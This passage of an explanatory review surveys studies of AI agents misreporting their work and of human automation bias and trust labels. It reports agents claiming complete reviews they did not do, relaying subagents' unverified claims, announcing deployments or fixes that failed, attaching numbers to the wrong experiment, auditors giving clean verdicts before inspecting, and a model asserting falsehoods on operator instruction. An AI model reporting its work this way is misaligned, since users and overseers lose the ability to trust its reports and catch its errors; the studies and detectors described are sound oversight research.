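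A model can also read a file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one proof, which was defective, and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, its summary gave the faulty step in its correct form, but the error remained in the file. Those reports also claimed a line-by-line check and said that every step was justified, although the faulty step had no justification. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and described the version it expected.

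### How well the result holds up

The coverage measure is lenient because it counts a file as covered once an agent touches it. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs but had seen only 57% of the text, and the experimenters did not count this as an overclaim. A stricter measure would probably find more false claims. The categories also ignore how much an agent skipped, so an agent that skipped one file of 221 could fall into the same category as one that skipped 239 of 240. But agents made the false claim at similar rates whether they had seen under 10% of the material or almost all of it, so small omissions do not explain the result.

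The experimenters had the AI judge assess each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission. Both count as misleading, so the disagreements barely changed the 80.4% figure. Human labels would still be a better test of whether readers would find the omissions misleading.

The tasks are a more serious limitation. There are only five, and the experimenters developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between developers. They also made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. The 67.9% figure therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, and a review of ten files might go much better.

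Some of the incomplete reading may also have been sensible. A planning brief doesn't obviously require opening all 519 documents, and accountants test selectively too. If the riskiest third of the files contains 80% of the flaws, a reviewer that reads only that third and catches 90% of the flaws in it will catch 72% of all flaws. If the chance of a flaw was 30% before the review, a clean report lowers it to 11%, compared with 23% if the reviewer had read a random third. Readers can take account of a good selection only if the report describes it. In one release check, Opus 5 said it had read about 100 files in full, chosen for their bearing on money and permissions, and had searched the other 120 or so for specific problems. It missed two of the four defects, but its user knew which files had received less attention.

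### Requiring subagents

Dividing a long review among several agents is an obvious way to increase coverage. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models, either requiring or prohibiting the use of subagents, in 600 runs each.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
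| Runs with at least one untouched file | 342 | 195 |
| Overclaims, as a share of all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. The last row looks like a decline in honesty because it covers a smaller group of runs. Claims of complete review also became more reliable. Even if every agent that touched all the files had said so, at most 55% of these claims would have been true without subagents, compared with 81% with them.

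When a review with subagents fell short, the user was very unlikely to hear about it. The main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### False claims in everyday coding work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined conversations between developers and coding agents from real projects. They checked 435 reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Their definition of an inaccurate report is broader than OverclaimBench's because it includes miscounted files and wrong technical explanations, so the two rates aren't comparable. Still, the result suggests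 that inaccurate reports are common outside tests designed to provoke them.

Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected. The largest group, 32%, overstated completeness. The sample excludes errors that no user noticed, which may follow a different pattern.

Real work often accompanied the false claims. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the change the developer had asked for was still missing. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. Resolving this kind of problem took 4.3 more messages from the user on average.

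Agents' admissions of incomplete work seem to deserve more trust than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build other agents to order, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent that reports unfinished work is therefore probably right, though with only 21 cases the true error rate for admissions could be as high as 13%.

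Automated checks can catch many false claims if they have access to the record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the preceding tool records and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. With a procedure based on the known kinds of error, the same model caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct, up from 79%. Some of the remaining false alarms came from excessive caution. When a report said that a successful installation had created a file, the detector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, though the installation normally creates it.

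### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A number can also be a claim that work was done. A table entry with four decimal places implies that someone ran the experiment and copied the result correctly. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested whether this was true of papers that nine AI research agents wrote about fifteen open scientific problems. The benchmark's AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity, which could suggest that the agents had invented their data.

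The researchers labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, and 211 of these were reported results rather than settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the results to a record of the experiment the paper described. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 did not appear in the files at all. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. One paper gave a standard deviation as an error rate, and another presented 1.57 seconds from a timer as a measure of computing overhead.

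Searching the files for each number is therefore a poor test. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the number belongs to the right result. For each number, it collects the set of words around it in the paper (C) and the set of words that label a matching value in the result files (E), and computes a score:

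score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with everything. The program then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are numbers slightly different from the original. It certifies the original only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

In one paper, the program matched an entropy of 0.8749 bits to an entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38 and certified it. The paper also gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but its best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The human labelers agreed that the value came from the wrong source.

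Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, including 27 of 29 on papers set aside for a final test. But it certified only 23% of the numbers. An estimated 57% of those it did not certify in the final test were also traceable, so someone who treated "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. "Certified" means only that the program found a matching record, not that the experiment was sound.

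A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. In the comparison sample, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable, so the two methods seem to make fairly different mistakes.

The program certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven. The benchmark's judge gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high integrity scores, yet the program certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge checks a few headline figures per paper, and Opus 5.5 may report those accurately but be less careful with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of the model's numbers to test it.

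### Auditor models: clean cases and missing citations

Auditor models' reports also contain claims about the audit itself. In *EAIR*, auditor models examined 100 records of AI teams; 44 contained a particular failure and 56 served as negative cases. With only a short prompt and free-text reports, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 87 findings, but only 42 had citations that all led to a real step and an exact quotation. When the experimenters required a fixed report format and supplied tools for checking citations, 80 of its 81 findings passed the same test.

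Even with the fixed format, GPT-5.6 Sol filed findings on 33 of the 56 negative cases. A case counted as negative if the expected failure had not occurred, so it could still contain other problems. In one, a customer service agent told a customer that concessions were in place when nobody had entered them in the account. An AI reviewer judged all 37 findings on the negative cases to be supported. A perfect score from an AI reviewer calls for some caution, but the examples suggest that many of these cases had real problems. A working citation shows only that the quoted step exists, so someone still has to judge whether it supports the finding.

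Grok 4.20 Reasoning used the required format correctly in 97 of 100 reports but detected only 18 of the 44 failures, and it filed no findings on 72 records. According to the tool logs, it missed failures because it started commands to inspect the record, waited less than a second and gave a clean verdict before the output arrived. If the chance of a failure is 30% before the audit, it is still at least 20% after a clean report from an auditor with that detection rate. The tool log shows the skipped inspection, but nothing in a well-formatted clean report would alert the reader to it.

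### What developers disclose about their own models

Developers have begun to report false completion claims in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding work.

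Secondhand accounts of the June card give more detail. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 sessions of internal use, which found six recurring failure patterns. Among other things, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor blog post, cites the card for a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

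That would be a large improvement, but it does not carry over to every kind of report. Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. Both figures could be accurate, because summarizing a code change is a different task from reviewing hundreds of files. The OverclaimBench figure is more relevant to a buyer who wants an AI system for long audits.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false statements by an earlier model, o3, to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training did not solve the problem for long reviews, though the models might have done worse without it.

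Newer models may make fewer false claims of completion. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That category presumably includes much besides false claims of completion, so the rate of those claims could have changed by more or less than half.

A model's honesty can also depend on its instructions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows operators' instructions to assert things it knows to be false. If a company told its review agent to call every review complete, the agent might do so even when it knew it had skipped files.

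## Automation bias: why people accept a machine's findings

A false claim in a safety report does most of its harm after someone accepts it. Readers could catch many such claims by checking, but automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output without checking it. Researchers first described this tendency in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Many recent experiments with professionals involve doctors, because experimenters can compare a doctor's reading with a known diagnosis.

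### Commission and omission errors

A commission error is following incorrect advice, such as when a maintainer rewrites correct code to fix a reported vulnerability that doesn't exist. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag. An engineer makes one if they read "no issues found", skip their usual review of the permission checks, and ship a service that lets customers read each other's invoices.

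People also make mistakes without a machine's help, so experimenters have to show that the person would otherwise have been right. A strict measure of commission errors counts "negative consultations", in which someone gives the right answer alone and changes it to a wrong one after wrong advice. To measure omission errors, researchers can compare how many problems people find with and without the aid, counting only problems that the aid misses.

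Relying too little on a machine is also a mistake. Human-factors researchers call it disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. A maintainer who has spent several evenings on false reports may ignore a correct one.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the experimenters had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

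| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists never rated the images without suggestions. Correct suggestions may therefore have raised the figures in the middle column. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the images correctly by themselves, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points rather than 60. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

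*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each group gave only 30 of these ratings per condition, so the very experienced readers may have been somewhat susceptible too.

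Training may not prevent commission errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

The rate of commission errors looks much lower in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. An answer counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, as the true percentage. In 38 of 560 AI-aided assessments (7%), an expert who had been correct without the AI switched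 to an incorrect answer after it gave wrong advice. In another 29, an expert corrected a mistake after correct advice. The AI also brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

The 7% figure and the 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all AI-aided assessments, including those where the AI was right. Dratsch and colleagues measured the fall only on images where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Those were 30% of the test, so a 60-point fall amounts to 18% of all readings. For very experienced radiologists, the fall was 37 points, or 11% of all readings. The 11% figure is not far from 7%, and it is the fairer comparison because more than half of the pathology experts had over 15 years of experience.

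Both figures may overstate the effect of wrong advice. The 11% fall is relative to results with correct advice, not results without advice. In the pathology study, experts might have changed some answers on a second look even without the AI. The study had no second unaided round, so it is unclear how many of the 38 switches the AI caused.

### When the machine misses something

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested for omission errors in ten readers from the UK's breast screening program. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The experimenters chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also fixed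 their gaze on these images slightly less often when using the AI.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 images without cancer that the AI had flagged, the readers' median rate of correct answers rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a possible reason. In one normal case, the AI marked three regions but gave them suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six readers wrongly marked something when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

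Another explanation is that the readers became less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise the rate of correct answers on normal images. The AI round always came second, so the design can't rule this out.

A human who signs off on an AI-written audit is in a similar position to the second readers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Two readers examined each mammogram, and the second made the final decision. As first readers, radiologists and an AI system each caught roughly 84% of cancers. Second readers caught 90.7% when the first reader was human but 85.2% when it was the AI. The second reading therefore added about six points after a human and less than two after the AI, though chance may account for part of that difference.

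### Why people skip the check

Skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose a check takes two hours and acting on a false finding wastes ten. If 94% of findings are true, accepting them unchecked wastes an average of 0.6 hours per finding, so checking isn't worth the time. If 56% are true, accepting them unchecked wastes 4.4 hours, and a reliable check would save time. Readers go wrong when they overestimate the share of labeled findings that are true, or ignore losses that fall on someone else.

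In one experiment, people were more likely to accept a machine's output, right or wrong, when correcting it took more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes how 2,784 crowdworkers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. All of them had to mark wrong figures, and a random half also had to enter the right ones. The half with the extra work made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others).

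Participants caught 82% of typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The experiment had no unaided group, so these errors might be equally hard to find without an AI suggestion. Still, a reader of a security report would probably notice a wrong file name more easily than a "vulnerability" that the project's rules exclude.

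People may also accept a machine's findings because its earlier ones were correct. A radiologist who didn't know how accurate Dratsch and colleagues' system was, but recognized that its first ten suggestions were correct, could reasonably estimate an 11/12 (92%) chance that the next would be too. Only 70% of the remaining suggestions were correct. If this is why the radiologists accepted the system's suggestions, they drew a reasonable conclusion from a misleading sample.

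Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a system's early performance affects how much people trust it. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, people relied more on a system and made more errors if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures in their own experiment either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how participants treated the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change participants' trust, especially without feedback. Participants' existing attitudes mattered more than the first three figures. Among those who had answered a survey on AI, people with favorable views missed more errors.

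People may also work with a system for years without learning how often its alerts are correct. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge the overall rate. Readers of safety reports may have the same difficulty if they rarely learn which findings turned out to be true.

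The evidence partly supports the idea that a heavy workload increases automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by showing experts half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The experts abandoned 19 correct answers after wrong AI advice with the countdown, and 19 without it. However, their estimates moved closer to the AI's under the countdown, and the wrong answers they switched to were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it.

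Fluent explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations alone could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while citing sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. The paper suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the task alone. A security report that explains a flaw and supplies a test is therefore probably safer to rely on than one that only explains it.

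Diffuse responsibility is the explanation with the weakest support. A developer may assume that the AI has checked the code, or that a colleague will. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But none of these experiments varied who would be held responsible for a mistake. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no clear difference, but it is a poor substitute for being responsible for a patient or a payments system.

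### Experts and realistic tasks

Part of the evidence for automation bias may come from people with little reason to care about the answers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their work, as in all four studies that did not detect the bias.

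These studies also differed in difficulty, since many that found the bias asked people to predict the future. Radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study followed wrong suggestions while doing a familiar task, so realistic work does not completely remove the bias.

Experience seems to protect people from false findings more than from missed ones. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' experience, and their sensitivity still fell sharply. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which older mammography software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. Skilled readers find more of the problems that software misses, so their sensitivity may fall further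 if they stop looking.

Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test why the model helped the physicians so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the wrong questions.

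### How help and harm can coexist

AI support has improved results in large medical trials, despite automation bias. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support caught 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. RSNA reports a smaller study in which 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent more time on regions that contained real lesions.

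An aid can help overall even if it makes people much worse at finding what it misses. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 71 of 100 flaws. With a scanner, the reviewer accepts every flaw the scanner flags but finds only 39% of the rest. If the scanner flags 80 of the flaws, together they find 88. If it flags 40, they find 63, fewer than the reviewer alone. The scanner must flag about 52 to break even. Experimenters who deliberately include many machine errors will therefore tend to find harm where a trial of the same system in ordinary use finds a benefit.

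In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane contrasts Taib and colleagues' result with a study published in the same journal a week later, in which AI support raised general radiologists' cancer detection toward the level of specialists. Pesapane attributes the difference to the person working with the AI. The share of cases the AI got wrong could explain at least as much of it.

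Sánchez suggests that how hard a finding is to check also matters. A radiologist can inspect a marked region in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why AI helped with mammograms but not with difficult diagnoses, although no trial in the review tested this explanation. If Sánchez is right, a scanner result that points to one line of code should cause less over-trust than an audit's conclusion that a whole system is safe.

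### Reviews of AI-written code and reports

Code review is probably the tested task most similar to reading a safety report. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review small programs with planted defects. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a GPT-4 review that they could edit. On average, they kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on the lines it had pointed out, while those who started from scratch commented on a wider range of code.

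Developers found a median of 50% of the planted defects with or without the AI review. The AI reviews already contained 42% of the defects on average. If developers had also found half of the remaining 58%, as they might have by searching independently, the total would have been about 71%. This estimate assumes that the defects GPT-4 missed were no harder to find than the others, but it still suggests that many developers largely stopped looking for new problems, which is an omission error. Developers who had the AI review saved no time and were no more confident in their own reviews.

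In a third version, the experimenters gave developers a review that identified every planted defect and was presented as automated. The developers kept nearly all of its findings and benefited from doing so.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites this experiment as a reason for caution, although GPT-4 is now an old model and a better reviewer would leave fewer defects to miss. It also describes a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at a company, where developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Projects took longer on average to close the changes.

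Believing that an AI wrote something does not necessarily make people careless. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. The practitioners read the labeled code about as thoroughly as the rest and looked at it for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The study did not measure how many errors they caught. A label that names an AI as the author may also prompt more suspicion than one saying the code has passed a check.

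There is little direct evidence on over-trust in safety reports. The students in Park and colleagues' audit exercise submitted most AI-drafted reports unchanged, but they were not professional auditors, and some drafts may have needed no changes. Trials in which security engineers or compliance officers act on a complete AI-written report are hard to find. The medical and coding results make it plausible that these readers over-trust reports too, but they don't show how often.

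A useful trial would give professionals reports that contain planted false findings and omit known flaws, then compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had no report. It would also need to record which files they opened and which tests they reran. Blanchard and colleagues found that few studies measure checking directly. A reader's final decision doesn't show whether they checked the evidence well, badly or not at all.

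## Whether the label itself raises trust

A reader might accept a wrong finding because of its wording, the reader's workload, or the word "confirmed" beside it. To isolate the label's effect, experimenters show everyone the same content and change only the label. Some seals and certificates clearly raised trust, while others had no measurable effect. Most participants were members of the public judging products or social media posts, so the results are limited evidence of how labels affect professionals reading audits.

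### The argument that labels cause over-trust

The argument has four premises:

1. Readers notice the label.
2. They treat it as evidence that the claim is true.
3. They therefore check less, or act on the claim sooner.
4. The label is less precise than they assume.

The fourth premise is essential, because a label causes over-trust only if it raises belief further than its precision warrants. Low precision alone doesn't show that this happens. Curl's maintainers accepted only one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the word doesn't mislead a maintainer who has learned to expect that rate.

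The argument holds even if only some readers respond to the label. Suppose half of readers notice it, and 30% of those take it as evidence and raise their credence by 30 percentage points. Average credence then rises by 4.5 points. If credence has a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with 130 people per group would detect that rise about 30% of the time. An experiment can therefore fail to detect an effect even when the label strongly influences a minority of readers.

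### The robo-adviser experiment

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested both "certified" and "verified". They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it a bank's adviser should invest. (The paper's abstract gives the sum as €10,000, but participants could enter any amount up to €100,000.)

Each participant saw one of four advisers. Three were versions of an AI system called FinBot: one with no label, one certified by TÜV (a well-known German testing organization), and one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth was a certified human. The proposed portfolio and the interview about investment goals were the same for everyone.

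| Adviser | Participants | Average trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no label | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither label raised reported trust (p = 0.52). Median investment differed by €15,000, but the statistical tests don't support an effect of the labels. If the labels had no effect, differences in average investment at least as large as those observed would appear in 54% of such experiments. A test based on ranks, which suits these unevenly spread amounts better, gives 42%. Many participants also chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few changed answers could move the median a long way.

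The null result for trust is more informative than the one for investment. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the proof's effect on trust runs from a fall of 0.34 points to a rise of 0.10, so any increase is probably small. The interval for investment runs from roughly €3,000 less to €12,000 more, so the proof could have had a sizable effect on behavior that the experiment was too small to detect.

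At least some participants noticed the proof. Those who read about it felt they understood the adviser better than those who saw no label did (3.30 compared with 2.95 on a five-point scale), although the description explained little about how FinBot chose investments. Participants also changed their minds despite the imaginary setting. Those later told that the adviser had made 10% a year reported far more trust than those told it had lost 3% a year. The text attributed the adviser's returns partly to market conditions, so they were weaker evidence about the adviser than participants seem to have thought.

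The descriptions may have offset the labels. The certificate's description warned that it did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and the proof's description warned that it did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. A careful reader might also have had good reason to ignore the proof, because it supposedly guaranteed that FinBot took clients' risk preferences and goals into account, which is useful but doesn't mean that its investments will make money.

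### Other experiments on seals and certificates

Studies disagree on whether seals on online shops increase trust. Kim and colleagues found in 2008 that they did not. Tausch and colleagues suggest that participants in that study may not have known or understood the seals. In 2016, Kim and a different group of colleagues found that seals increased trust and reduced people's concerns about a shop. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews this work before testing labels for AI, concludes that such effects are "not universal".

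*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but did increase it among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted seals verifying AI systems more than any other kind, but understood them least.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues provide the clearest early evidence of an effect in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They surveyed 302 people chosen to match the Swiss population. Participants rated six imaginary uses of AI on a 100-point scale before and after seeing a certification label.

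| Uses of AI | Trust before | Trust after | Willingness to use before | Willingness to use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes (medical diagnosis, hiring, loans) | 49.4 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes (music, route planning, price comparison) | 66.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The design probably exaggerates the effect, because people who rate a system, see a label, and then answer the same question again can easily guess which way the researchers expect their rating to change.

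de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and still found an increase. In their first experiment, 128 people read about an AI system that screens job applications. A "trustworthy AI" label raised trust in its competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and intention to use it by 1.10 points. The second experiment, with 232 people, found an increase in trust of 2.06 points for the same label and 2.63 for a version that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The list named the principles but gave no results for any of them, so readers had little reason to trust the longer label more.

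Both of these samples were recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment used 846 people from a sample designed to represent the UK population, and the label raised trust in the system's competence by only about 0.8 points. That is probably the best estimate of the three, but it may still overstate the label's effect. Participants who saw the label read that a panel of experts had checked the system, while the others read that it "has not received a certification label". Readers might take that sentence as a bad sign, and ordinary products without a label seldom mention that they lack one.

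These studies differ from the robo-adviser experiment in how much other information participants had. De Almeida and colleagues explained the label but described the system only briefly. FinBot's users had an interview, a portfolio and a bank that had used the system since 2022. A label may have more influence when readers know little else. Differences in wording and samples could also explain the conflicting results, and no experiment has varied all of these factors separately.

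### The trust tipping point

Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, propose that people want to judge a website with little effort. On this account, if the site already looks trustworthy enough, they stop looking for reasons to trust it, and a certificate adds nothing. If it looks doubtful, they pay attention to the certificate and trust the site more. The level of perceived trustworthiness at which the certificate stops helping is called the trust tipping point.

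Adam and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. Certificates made websites below the tipping point seem more trustworthy, but not websites above it. They also did not make visitors more likely to register on a site already above it. The field experiment is valuable because many studies of labels measure only what people say they would do.

Ordinary Bayesian updating could produce a similar pattern without any tipping point. Suppose sound websites are twice as likely as unsound ones to have a certificate. Seeing one doubles the odds that a site is sound, which raises 50% confidence to 67% but 90% confidence only to 95%. A study might easily miss the second increase and report that the certificate had no effect. To distinguish the two explanations, a study would have to measure trust at many starting levels and see whether the effect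 shrinks gradually or stops at some point.

Researchers can also use the tipping point to explain almost any null result unless they locate the threshold before the experiment. Wischnewski and colleagues use it to explain theirs, but average trust in the unlabeled FinBot was near the middle of the scale, which seems low if trust was already too high for a label to raise it. Scharowski and colleagues found larger gains where trust started lower, as the theory predicts, but trust also rose for low-stakes uses, where it started at 67 points out of 100.

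If the theory applies to safety reports, a fluent, well-organized report may pass the tipping point before anyone adds "certified". Removing the label would then do little to reduce over-trust, because the writing alone would have persuaded the reader.

### What readers take a label to mean

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a true label. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, an accountants' seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers also expected better products from shops that had it.

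Readers could make a similar mistake with the label that Scharowski and colleagues used. It is a real Swiss label with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running, but one interviewee noticed that nothing on the label showed how often an AI system gave correct answers. Another admitted to often not reading the text on labels. The researchers did not ask survey participants why their trust rose, so some may have valued better data protection. But the label gave them little reason to be more confident in the system's medical diagnoses.

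Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, measured this kind of mistake directly in an experiment on AI-generated images. They showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half of the images were AI-generated, and half of the claims in each set were false, so an "AI-Generated" label was accurate about the image but gave no evidence about whether the claim was true.

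People used the AI labels as evidence about whether the accompanying claims were true. Those who saw labels were less likely than a group that saw none to believe claims beside AI-generated images, whether the claims were true or false. They were also more likely to believe false claims beside real photographs, perhaps because they assumed the platform had flagged anything suspicious. The labels made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

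The effects were small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI-generated image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Relying on the label might also be sensible on a real platform, if false posts there use AI-generated images more often than true ones do. The experiment removed that connection, so it shows that people rely on the label out of habit even where it doesn't help, but not how often the habit misleads them in daily life.

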